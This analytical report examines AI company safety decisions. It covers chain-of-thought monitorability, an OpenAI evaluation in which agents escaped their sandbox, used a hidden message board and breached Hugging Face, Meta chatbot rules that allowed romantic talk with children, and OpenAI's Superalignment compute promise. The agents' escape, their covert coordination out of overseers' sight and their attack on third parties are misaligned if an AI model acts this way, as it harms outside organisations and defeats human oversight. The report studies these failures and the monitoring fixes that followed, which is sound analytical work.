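Protecting readable reasoning may require a larger sacrifice than a dispute about one technique suggests. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that whenever a model gets better at predicting text, the basic skill behind its other abilities, it can also do more without writing its reasoning down. If that is right, a company would have to slow the improvement of its models to fully protect readable reasoning, because banning an architecture wouldn't be enough. The same post notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both discussing how to move beyond chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, had already conceded that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is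 progressively diminishing" (quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*).

The disagreement over Astra wasn't simply between safety people and product people. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, observed that the people arguing had co-written the 2025 warning. They included Pachocki and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation and who publicly challenged Pachocki's reply. Of the two, only Pachocki worked for a company that had a model to launch. They had agreed on much of the evidence and on why readable reasoning matters, but they disagreed about how much of it a developer may give up.

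## Early warnings before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

A model's written reasoning can reveal misbehaviour only if a person or a monitor reads it. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, without a monitor reading their reasoning. The models ran as agents, which use software tools and work through long tasks without a person approving each step. Many got stuck on the test, found a way onto the internet and searched for the answers. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform millions of developers use to share AI models and datasets, and took credentials, source code and some internal data. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that had used an unauthorised message board. Around 700 of them took part in the attack, and about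 95% ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, as Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*.

Most of the chronology comes from two documents OpenAI published on 26 August, a technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), Mowshowitz complained that the technical report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. We therefore know fairly well when staff noticed something, but not why they responded as they did.

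### Four warnings in eight weeks

| Date | Who noticed, and what | How staff treated it | What happened to the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI does not mention an incident being opened | It continued |
| 27 June | On-call staff traced a scan of the internal network to the hacking test | A security alert with a known source | They advised that the run did not have to stop |
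| 5 July | Incident responders found that agents had taken administrator control of a server that had crashed | A security incident | The tests resumed on 7 July, after repairs |
| 19 July | Responders investigated unusual activity on internal accounts | A security incident, which they linked to Hugging Face the next day | They began stopping the runs within six hours |

OpenAI's agents left messages for each other on an internal server that supplied them with software packages. On 12 May an agent left a note there asking others for a missing file, and the practice spread. OpenAI has not named the team that noticed this in late May or said what the team did about it. According to the company, the leaders responsible for the July response were unaware of this message board and did not see the significance of the agents' communication.

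Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, writes that in May OpenAI saw its models leaving their enclosure and let the evaluation continue. The effect on training may have been worse. OpenAI later found that serious unauthorised communication rose sharply during one of the training runs that produced the prototype. The agents that rebuilt the message board in July had been trained while the first board existed, so May was probably the easiest time to intervene. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the team that noticed the problem had the authority to stop a training run.

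The warning of 27 June is the most informative. Agents had gained administrator control of the package server the evening before. The on-call staff linked the network scan to the hacking test and recognised that the agents were using the server as a message board and a route into the rest of the network. When OpenAI's leaders handled the crash eight days later, they did not know about the message board, although some of the company's own responders did. OpenAI has not identified who received the advice to carry on, or who had the final word.

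By 5 July the people in charge clearly could act. They took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw that had given the agents control, and reported the flaw to the software's maker. The rebuilt server came online early on 6 July, and less than 47 hours later agents reached the internet through it again. By that afternoon they had a new message board. Nobody has published who approved the restart.

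Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been broken into. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask whether any OpenAI data was affected. OpenAI linked the break-in to its agents on 20 July, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face told them it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

Another early warning may have come from a German wiki where agents had been posting pages, which moderators began deleting in June (Fortune, 2026). The activity stopped abruptly after visits by people or entities connected to OpenAI web addresses, and outside researchers inferred that employees had found out and shut the agents down. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, and the run might have ended for another reason. If the researchers are right, some OpenAI staff did treat unauthorised activity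 as a reason to stop a run, but the company drew no general lesson from it.

### One event, three diagnoses

Responders could diagnose what they found on 5 July as a reliability fault, a security fault or a sign of misalignment. A crashed server is a reliability fault, and the job is to get it running again. An unauthorised administrator account is a security fault, so responders look for the hole, close it and cancel the stolen credentials. The agents had also learned to get around restrictions when a task was too hard. This is misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals or uses methods its developers did not intend. Closing one hole does not help much, because a misaligned model may look for another. Responders need to keep the model away from the tools it has misused, find out why it behaves this way, and get some evidence that the behaviour has changed before they let it continue.

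OpenAI responded reasonably well to the reliability and security faults. But it was running the intruding agents itself and could have shut them down at any moment, which security teams usually cannot do because they face intruders from outside. When OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, it set the same kind of agents to work on the same kind of task.

If OpenAI had asked why the agents were looking for a way out, it would have been led to the test itself. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. Agents rarely gave up, and the longer OpenAI let them work, the more likely they were to join the message board. The company now trains models to ask for clarification or stop when a task is broken, a change in behavior that repairing a server could not have produced.

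The on-call staff had a harder problem than it may seem, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack. Learning that a suspicious scan came from the test might well have reassured them. The important detail was that the agents were attacking the company's own network rather than the practice software they had permission to attack.

OpenAI took time to change its diagnosis of the break-in. It later wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had first understood the break-in "primarily as a security issue". By September it had notified dozens of outside organisations about various kinds of misaligned activity. According to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), some of this activity, such as "agent spam" (OpenAI's name for agents' unwanted posts on other people's websites), fell outside the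 usual security categories.

Some critics think "misalignment" is the wrong diagnosis, and one that is convenient for OpenAI. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that managers set the agents' goals and limits, and that the break-in followed 64 days of ordinary operational failures. They warn investigators, including the Federal Trade Commission, a Senate subcommittee and several state attorneys general, that starting from the model's behaviour could help OpenAI defend itself.

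They are right that people made every decision in the table, and that OpenAI could control the agents once it decided to. Their count of 64 days runs until 29 July, when OpenAI shut down a last, little-used copy of the prototype. Counting to 19 July, when staff began stopping the runs, gives 54 days, which is hardly better. But the diagnosis of misalignment doesn't excuse management. It means managers have to stop the model as well as fix the server, which is more than the security diagnosis requires. On 5 July OpenAI treated the problem as a conventional failure, and the repair lasted two days.

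### Why customers had more protection than the laboratory

The hacking test lacked several safeguards that were in place when customers used OpenAI's models: classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests, standing instructions to stay within bounds, and, in the company's coding product, a second model that can review risky actions before they happen. OpenAI also had monitors that read the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents and checked for misbehaviour during many of its most important training runs, but it had not connected them to these evaluations.

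After the incident, OpenAI tried these safeguards on the same kind of test. The customer version's instructions and surrounding software reduced attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. The reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs staff checked. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

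These figures probably overstate how well the safeguards would have worked. OpenAI called some of the experiments preliminary, and it had improved its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour after seeing what the agents did. Still, the monitors would not have needed to be sophisticated, since one agent wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". Later models' reasoning may not stay readable, but these agents' reasoning was, and nobody was using it.

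OpenAI had a good reason to leave out some of the safeguards. The test was meant to measure the most a model could do, so that the company would know what protection to build before a release, and a model that refuses to hack gets a low score even if it is able to. The same reason may apply to the standing instructions, but it does not apply to monitoring, because a monitor that only reads the reasoning and alerts a person does not change the score.

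The safety evaluation ran with fewer precautions than the product, although the ideal types would lead us to expect researchers to be more careful than product staff. The most likely reason is that OpenAI had tied its safeguards to the release of a model. Before release, a model has to pass evaluations that can block it, and if it does harm afterward, customers complain and sometimes sue. A prototype that nobody plans to sell never reaches that stage. OpenAI had also tested the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agents worked, and believed that it would hold, so researchers would have had little reason to watch the agents closely.

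In this case commercial exposure seems to have made the company more cautious. This doesn't fit well with a theory that product logic always makes companies less careful. It fits the explanation based on self-interest reasonably well, because a company protects itself first where it expects to pay for harm.

### Pressure to keep the tests moving

People inside the company said commercial pressure also affected the tests. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two employees emailed top executives about security months before the agents broke out, and that executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that models could come out on time. The newspaper also reported that independent researchers had found several security flaws at OpenAI, which the company at first dismissed. OpenAI responded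 that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

This is the most direct evidence of a product logic in the case, because the executives gave the release schedule as their reason. It also explains how a safety test can come under commercial pressure. If a model has to be tested before it can go on sale, precautions that slow the tests also delay the sale. That delay has a commercial cost, and whoever is responsible for the launch date will want the tests to finish.

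However, a general warning about weak security is less specific than a report that agents are on the internet. The emails came months before the July break-in, and a manager could reject them as too vague but still stop a run after learning of the message board. No one has reported that the on-call staff were thinking about the schedule on 27 June.

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned in the autumn and blamed the company's general way of working. In an essay quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), Robinson argued that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, looking for problems and improving its safeguards in response. Robinson said this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. Robinson knew the launch process well after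 three and a half years there, but this is the judgement of someone who had decided to leave.

OpenAI was under competitive pressure. Altman admitted to Time that the company had made missteps in product direction and in the early stage of training, where "we fell behind where we wanted to be" (quoted in iPhone in Canada, *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Stumbled as Rogue AI Agents Escaped Test Sandbox*, 2026). A company in that position has more to lose from each week of delay, which raises *C* in the inequality *p* × *H* > *C*. Even so, OpenAI would have lost much less by stopping one evaluation for a few days than it did through the pause it eventually chose.

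### Whether OpenAI's own policy required a halt

By late July the argument had moved from the missed warnings to the model itself. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*, reported that several experts thought the models might have entered OpenAI's most dangerous risk category, for which the company's own policy was supposed to require a temporary halt.

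In the April 2025 version of that policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI committed to halting further development of a model with "Critical" capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. In cybersecurity, one sign of Critical capability was the ability to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a high-level goal.

There is a good case that the prototype qualified. Its agents found and combined previously unknown flaws without human direction, and OpenAI concluded that autonomous agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments". However, the agents got into Hugging Face partly by using credentials that users had exposed publicly. Hundreds of them also pooled their work, and some used far more computing than customers can buy. The framework was written for the abilities of a model, so it is debatable whether what many agents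 achieve together should count. It probably should, since anyone who can run one copy can usually run many.

OpenAI stopped training and using the prototype on 25 July, 12 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. In its August documents, it described this as a response to the incident but did not make clear whether the framework had required it. It also wrote that models of Astra's class "may have cyber-critical capabilities", and it set stricter monitoring rules for them. Because OpenAI wrote "may", outsiders cannot tell whether it thought the duty to halt had been triggered and then met, or had never been triggered.

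### The pause and the 30-minute rule

OpenAI's responders blocked the hacking test, shut down every workload that used the prototype's family of models, and locked away the weights. In August the company also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards models for good results, on its latest models intended for release. It moved staff to security and alignment work. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August, and OpenAI described the cost and the delays to its research as significant.

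The August pause delayed Astra by weeks at most, if at all, since OpenAI released the model on 3 September. Jackson and Ford thought the pause sensible "whatever its motivation". Who ordered it is unknown. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* noted that the team most associated with such restraint had been split up a month earlier.

The new rules address most of the gaps in the chronology. OpenAI now requires a monitor to read the reasoning in all training and testing where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra-class models, this requirement applies whenever they use tools. The most serious alerts page security and research staff at any hour, who can end the experiment. If they cannot confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a system that would automatically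 end an evaluation when nobody responds.

OpenAI also promised to define which kinds of model behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve restarting it. Much of this was still in preparation in August. The need for these rules suggests that authority had been unclear in June and July, when one group could advise against stopping a run and another could restart the tests without knowing what the first had seen.

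The 30-minute rule speeds up the response and also shifts the burden of proof. On 27 June the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, a serious alert stops the run unless staff can show that nothing is wrong. Anthropic's 2025 rule for unclear test results assigned the burden the same way. OpenAI could weaken the new rule by narrowing what counts as a serious alert, and losing a day of training to a false alarm will give it some reason to do so.

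### How far poor communication explains the case

OpenAI mostly attributes the failure to poor communication. One team knew about the message board but the leaders of the response did not, so they repaired a server when they should have stopped a model. Poor communication could explain this without any difference in values. The company's conduct after 19 July supports that explanation, because once the leaders understood what had happened, they stopped the tests and then gave up weeks of training, and nobody has reported that product staff resisted.

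Poor communication explains the advice of 27 June less well. The on-call staff knew the main facts, including the message board, and still judged that the run could continue. Better communication would have passed on their judgement along with the facts, and the leaders might well have accepted it. The emails to executives are also hard to explain this way, since those warnings reached the top of the company and had no effect, apparently because of the schedule.

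Neither difficulty is evidence of the two camps the theory describes. The people who made the decision on 27 June were responders whose job was to protect the company, and there is no record of a safety researcher asking them to stop the run and losing the argument to a product manager. The clearest division was between security specialists and alignment specialists, who are trained to see different problems in the same event. Both groups would belong on the safety side of the table of ideal types.

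Another possibility, drawn from Vaughan's account of Challenger, is that staff had grown used to agents misbehaving. Models often cheat on tests, which OpenAI describes as a common problem that it is constantly fixing, so one more agent looking for a shortcut may not have seemed alarming. But Vaughan could trace how each accepted risk became a precedent for the next. At OpenAI, the leaders who approved the repairs in July reportedly didn't know what staff had accepted in May and June, so they could hardly have treated those decisions as precedents.

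Poor communication therefore explains the restart on 7 July better than it explains the decision to continue in June. The burden of proof matters more for the June decision, because staff needed a reason to stop the run but not to continue it. The product logic would predict this rule, although the run was a safety test and the people applying the rule were not selling anything. They may have just made the ordinary assumption that work in progress goes on. If the only problem had been that the right people were not told, OpenAI could have fixed it by alerting more people, but it also changed what happens when the people who receive an alert are unsure.

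## Meta's rules for chatbots that talk to minors

OpenAI's own account of the Hugging Face break-in left out most of what its employees were thinking. Meta's companion chatbots are AI characters that people talk to as friends or romantic partners. The best evidence about them comes from Meta's chatbot rulebook, which Reuters obtained, and internal messages, which the state of New Mexico obtained through a lawsuit. The messages name some of the employees and record the reasons they gave each other in early 2024, well before chatbots became an issue in that case.

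### What the rulebook allowed

Meta's rulebook, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages and set out which chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's AI products. The Reuters report of August 2025, carried by Global News in *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, quotes a rule that allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". The rules also allowed a chatbot to tell children they were attractive, and one sample answer praised the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. The rules did forbid describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

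According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, along with the company's chief ethicist. When Reuters sent questions in early August, Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role play with children. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said these passages were erroneous and contradicted the company's policies, which prohibited sexualised role play between adults and minors. He admitted enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta did not change other passages that Reuters had flagged, and declined to release the new version.

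Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reports a second defence from a Meta representative, who said the passages were hypotheticals and not actual policy. That distinction is weak because people who train a chatbot need worked examples to know which answers to approve, so if the examples allow romance with a child, the policy they apply allows it too.

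### How harm became a matter of wording

People who rate chatbot answers all day need rules that settle each case quickly, and the standards provided them by sorting sample answers into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Reviewers no longer had to decide whether a chatbot should engage in romantic talk with a child, only which compliments it could give. A few words could make one description of a child acceptable and another description of the same child unacceptable.

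The standards handled other subjects in the same way. They allowed a chatbot to write that a living British royal had a sexually transmitted infection if it added that the claim was untrue. They barred it from demeaning people because of their race, but allowed it to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. If a user asked for a topless picture of Taylor Swift, the chatbot could instead produce a picture of her holding an enormous fish.

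This method works acceptably for pictures, where most of the harm is in the picture itself. It works badly for companion chatbots, because a child can become attached to one over months of conversation even if every message would pass. OpenAI had a similar problem with emotional dependence on ChatGPT, which its tests for dangerous answers did not measure.

Meta may have carried the method over from social media, where moderators judge posts written by other people. Evelyn Douek, who studies speech rules at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that allowing a user to post troubling material is different from producing it. Lenient rules for posts protect users' freedom to speak, but that justification is much weaker when the company's own software writes the flirtatious messages.

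The document also stated that its rules did not necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" answers. An ethicist or lawyer could therefore approve a passage without believing the answer was good for a child, as long as they believed it was not bad enough to forbid. Reuters did not report who drafted the passage on romance, who could have vetoed it, or whether Meta's child-safety staff saw it. US Senator Hawley (2025) demanded every draft of the standards and wanted to know who had approved them.

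### What safety staff warned of in 2024

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 over the exploitation of children on Facebook and Instagram. The case came to include chatbots partly because of its timing. The parties in the large California cases had finished gathering evidence by August 2025, while Torrez was still collecting documents from Meta (Axios, 2025). *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (Axios, 2025) reports that Torrez won a dispute in November over whether Meta had to produce chatbot records. If the New Mexico case had followed California's timetable, the public might never have seen these messages.

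The state filed a selection of them in January 2026. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) attributed the claim in its title to a court filing. One reprint, Aaj TV's *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (2026), wrongly attributed it to the court. A party to the case had alleged it, and no judge had ruled on it.

In January 2024, around the time the chatbots launched, Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults create romantic companions that were under 18. Sinha did not think such a product was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that safety staff should push to block it because "it sexualizes minors".

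Nick Clegg, who ran global policy until early 2025, warned in an email that sexual conversation could become teenagers' main use of the companions. He asked whether Meta wanted its products to be known for that and predicted a backlash. Other employees wanted a control to let parents turn the chatbots off.

The filing's evidence about the views of Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, comes entirely from other people's messages. One employee reported in February that Zuckerberg wanted to stop companions from having explicit conversations with at least the younger teenagers, and to stop adults from using underage characters for romance. According to a summary of a meeting on 20 February, Zuckerberg asked for rules "less restrictive than proposed" and for racier conversations for adults. In March an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls", but that the generative AI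 group's leaders had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision. The same exchange mentioned work on "Romance AI chatbots" that people under 18 would be allowed to use.

Torrez alleged that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", had rejected its safety staff's recommendations. Stone accused the state of cherry-picking and said that even the documents it chose showed Zuckerberg ordering limits on explicit chatbots for younger users and on underage romantic characters.

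Meta has a point about Sinha's objection, since Zuckerberg reportedly agreed with it within weeks. The allegation is better supported on parental controls and on romantic chatbots for teenagers. But the agreement on underage characters did not achieve much. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal found sexualised underage characters among Meta's chatbots, and that the chatbots would engage in sexual role play with users of any age. If Zuckerberg had set the limits as reported, this was a decoupling of policy from practice. NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* reports that Damon McCoy, an expert witness for New Mexico, later cited Meta's own tests, in which chatbots broke the company's content policies up to 67% of the time. That is the worst figure, not an average, but it is hard to reconcile with a policy that governed what the chatbots did.

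The messages also weaken Meta's claim that the passage on romance was a mistake. If staff were building romantic chatbots for under-18s in March 2024, the product required a rule that permitted romantic conversations with minors. The example of the eight-year-old may well have been a mistake, since nobody in the messages proposed romance for children that young and Meta does not allow them to have accounts.

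### What the court decided

Meta tried to keep mentions of chatbots out of a jury trial over what it had told the public about the safety of its platforms. Wired's *Meta Seeks to Bar Mentions of Mental Health* (2026) quotes Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who once defended the company, calling this and other requests "quite aggressive". The trial ran from 2 February to 24 March 2026. Jurors found 75,000 violations of New Mexico's consumer protection law and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. Meta said it disagreed and would appeal, according to WTOP (2026).

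Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard a second phase without a jury, and ruled on 6 August that Facebook and Instagram had contributed to a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a whole community. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, mostly for treating young people's mental health. *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), from New Mexico's First Judicial District Court, devotes only four of its 201 numbered paragraphs to chatbots. One records an expert's testimony that adults and adolescents could misuse them for sexualised conversations. In the others, the judge observes that Meta's lawyers had argued at length that teenagers get around safety tools, yet the company "expressed exasperated surprise" that people misused its chatbots. He found that Meta should have expected this misuse, which Clegg's email had come close to predicting.

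Biedscheid ordered Meta to prevent users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised conversations with its chatbots. Meta must also stop adults there from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss such an interaction with a minor, which overlaps with what Sinha and Davis wanted to block in early 2024. The court found that the misuse was foreseeable, but the judgment does not mention Zuckerberg, the 2024 messages or the content standards, and it makes no finding about who at Meta overruled whom.

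New Mexico had also asked for a monitor, paid for by Meta, who could investigate the company's internal systems and receive confidential reports from its employees (Fortune, 2026). People in Sinha's position could have gone to the monitor when their own leaders said no. The judge refused because the state had been too vague about what the monitor would measure and by what standard, but the order still allows one to be appointed for a specific dispute.

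The order lasts five years, not counting time under appeal if Meta posts a bond. ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reported that the measures protect only children in New Mexico, that Meta had no deadline for introducing them, and that the company planned to appeal. Other cases may produce more documents. Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones (2026), in *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico for teen mental health fund*, reported that Tennessee's case had been on trial since July and that a federal trial over the claims of 29 states was due to start in August. Both cases concern social media more than chatbots. The same is true of the separate, much larger New Mexico judgment covered in Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*, which was about what Meta told the public about users' data.

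### What came before each restriction

| Date | Advice or pressure | What Meta did |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Safety staff objected to underage romantic characters and asked for parental controls | Released the chatbots; leaders refused the parental controls |
| April and May 2025 | The Wall Street Journal reported sexual role play; state attorneys general wrote to Meta | Denied that it had neglected protections; the passage on romance stayed in the standards |
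| Early August 2025 | Reuters asked about the standards | Removed the passage |
| October 2025 | Senators and attorneys general had demanded answers since August | Announced parental controls |
| January 2026 | The New Mexico trial was about to begin | Suspended teenagers' access to AI characters |
| August 2026 | The court ordered limits on chatbots in New Mexico | Said that it would appeal |

The internal advice had some effect if Zuckerberg did order the limits that Stone described. But every restriction whose timing is publicly known came after outside pressure, and parental controls came more than a year and a half after staff asked for them.

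The sequence is clearest in August 2025. In May, the South Carolina Attorney General (2025) and others had asked Meta whether it had removed guardrails to allow sexual or romantic role play. Meta kept the passage in its rules for about ten weeks after that letter, then removed it within days of a journalist's questions. The attorneys general had asked about the chatbots' behaviour, which Meta could discuss in general terms, whereas Reuters had the text of the rules and was going to print it. Senator Markey, who had already written to Zuckerberg about chatbots in September 2023, complained that Meta did not revise its rules until Reuters made them public. Meta actually removed the passage just before publication, though that is a weak defence.

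The cause of the later steps is harder to identify. After the Reuters report, Hawley demanded documents, and the National Association of Attorneys General (2025) warned AI companies that today's children would grow up with the consequences of their choices. The trial was also approaching. Meta said it was suspending teenagers' access until the new parental controls were ready. That is a reasonable step, but Meta had announced those controls in October and left access open for another three months, until a jury was about to hear the case.

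### Whether leaders chose between known costs

Perhaps staff on both sides understood the risk in the same way, and senior leaders weighed it against the downsides of acting. The messages support the idea of a shared understanding fairly well. Nobody quoted in them denies that teenagers would use companions for sexual conversations, and Zuckerberg reportedly accepted at least one of the limits that safety staff wanted. Clegg's objection was partly about Meta's reputation, which any executive can weigh. Poor communication explains some of the Hugging Face case but little of this one, because the request for parental controls reached the top of the company and was refused.

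The timing fits this explanation too. In early 2024 the harm to Meta (*H* in *p* × *H* > *C*) was a backlash that Clegg predicted but that had not yet happened. By January 2026 Meta had received hostile press coverage and was facing legislators and a jury. Safety staff had described the danger to children two years earlier, so the main change was the increased danger to Meta.

It is less clear what Meta would have lost by adding parental controls. None of the published messages estimates the lost use, and in none of them does Zuckerberg mention growth or revenue. According to the summary of the February meeting, Zuckerberg thought the "narrative should be framed around" principles of choice and non-censorship. Those principles could explain looser rules for adults, but they are a strange reason to refuse parental controls, which give families an additional choice. The word "framed" also suggests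 that the meeting was discussing how to present the decision. The real reason may have been commercial, as a product logic would predict, but the messages do not establish that.

The rulebook is also hard to explain as the result of weighing risks and benefits. Meta would have lost almost nothing by deleting the example of the eight-year-old, since children that age were not supposed to be on its platforms, and keeping it risked a scandal. Anyone who had thought about that trade-off would have deleted the example long before a reporter asked. Yet it stayed in the document through review by lawyers, policy staff, engineers and an ethicist.

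The reviewers may not have read every page. But they were also likely checking whether the rules separated permitted from forbidden wording clearly enough, and assumed that the chatbots would have such conversations. If so, the document's form affected what they noticed, and a theory of institutional logics can explain this better than a theory of self-interest can. That explanation does not divide the company into a safety side and a product side, though, because staff from both kinds of department approved the text. Sinha's objection in January 2024 concerned a different question, whether Meta should make and market a product at all, and a list of acceptable answers gave nobody a place to raise it.

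## Computing power and staff promised to OpenAI's safety teams

Meta's safety staff saw the danger of romantic chatbots early but lost the argument. A safety team can also fail before any argument starts, because it lacks the staff or computing power to produce a finding. This kind of failure fits the explanation based on power, and it could leave a theory of two logics with little to explain, since there would be no warning for anyone to dismiss.

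The best-documented example is a promise OpenAI made in July 2023, when it set up its Superalignment team. The team lasted only ten months, and both of its leaders have left the company. But OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff several times since then, most recently in the summer of 2026, and people still argue about how many resources a safety team should get and whom it should answer to.

### What the 20% promise meant

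Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder, led Superalignment with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. They had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. They planned to build an AI system roughly as good as a human at alignment research, then use enormous amounts of computing power to run it at scale. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". ("Compute" is computing power, mainly time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models.)

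The words "to date" seem to limit the promise to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The Decoder read it that way, as a fifth of "today's secured computing power". The South China Morning Post wrote of computing power that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which readers could easily take to include chips not yet bought. The difference between the two readings grows as OpenAI buys more chips. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in the first year and doubled its total every year.

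| Year | OpenAI's total | A fifth of each year's total | A fifth of the 2023 stock, every year | A fifth of the 2023 stock, spread over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 (20%) | 20 (20%) | 5 (5%) |
| 2 | 200 | 40 (20%) | 20 (10%) | 5 (2.5%) |
| 3 | 400 | 80 (20%) | 20 (5%) | 5 (1.3%) |
| 4 | 800 | 160 (20%) | 20 (2.5%) | 5 (0.6%) |
| All four years | 1,500 | 300 (20%) | 80 (5.3%) | 20 (1.3%) |

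The doubling is hypothetical, but any fast growth would have the same effect. If the promise covered a fifth of the 2023 stock every year, the team's share would fall from 20% to 2.5% even if OpenAI took no chips away. The researchers would get 15 times as much computing power under the most generous reading of the promise as under the least generous one.

It was also unclear who would get the computing power. OpenAI dedicated it to the problem of controlling superintelligence and expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted experiments that other groups ran. The company apparently never settled any of this internally. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team's work who said there was no clear way to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. In that case, nobody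 could have shown before 2027 that OpenAI had broken its promise.

### Requests refused

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never received anything close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If the promise was for 20% every year, then by their account OpenAI broke it. If it was for 5% a year, or for a large allocation at the end, their account doesn't show whether OpenAI kept it.

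OpenAI allocated its computing power every quarter, and researchers could ask for more between allocations. According to the same people, executives routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. The team published experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but it lacked the computing power for its more ambitious ideas.

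Leike resigned in May 2024, days after Sutskever. Giving his reasons on X, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman (2024) quotes him telling the colleagues who were staying that he believed they could "ship" the change in culture that OpenAI needed. The company disbanded the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other posts.

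Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that they were grateful to Leike and that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. As Kahn reports it, their reply did not address the refused requests, and OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about them.

Research teams at AI companies nearly always want more chips than they can have, so a refusal alone means little. Kahn's sources didn't say how often OpenAI refused other teams. They attributed the shortage to the team's loss of influence. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work after the board reinstated Altman, which left the team without the one person influential enough to win it computing power. Five sources said the shortage then got worse. Another said the team had been short of computing power from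 the beginning, when Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, was leading it. If so, losing him can't be the whole explanation. All the sources spoke anonymously, some because they feared losing their jobs or shares.

Much of the explanation is that a chip running an alignment experiment can't also serve a ChatGPT user or help train the next product. Making the promise in July 2023 took nothing from other teams and helped OpenAI recruit (the announcement ended with an appeal for applicants), but keeping it meant that somebody had to give up computing power every quarter afterwards. In the inequality *p* × *H* > *C*, the cost *C* was immediate, while *H* was a harm from systems that did not exist yet. The result looks like decoupling, since OpenAI made a public commitment but apparently set its quarterly budgets without regard to it.

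The reply from Altman and Brockman is the best evidence here for the two-logics account. Kahn took it to mean that OpenAI would concentrate on testing models under development and do less theoretical work on how to make later ones safe. That judgement about which evidence deserves computing power favours the short time horizon of a product logic. A company that funds safety research mainly when it concerns the next release will seldom find out about more distant dangers. But Superalignment's work was partly experimental. It had planned to study many of its problems on existing models, and did so in the December 2023 experiments.

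### Where the people and the work went

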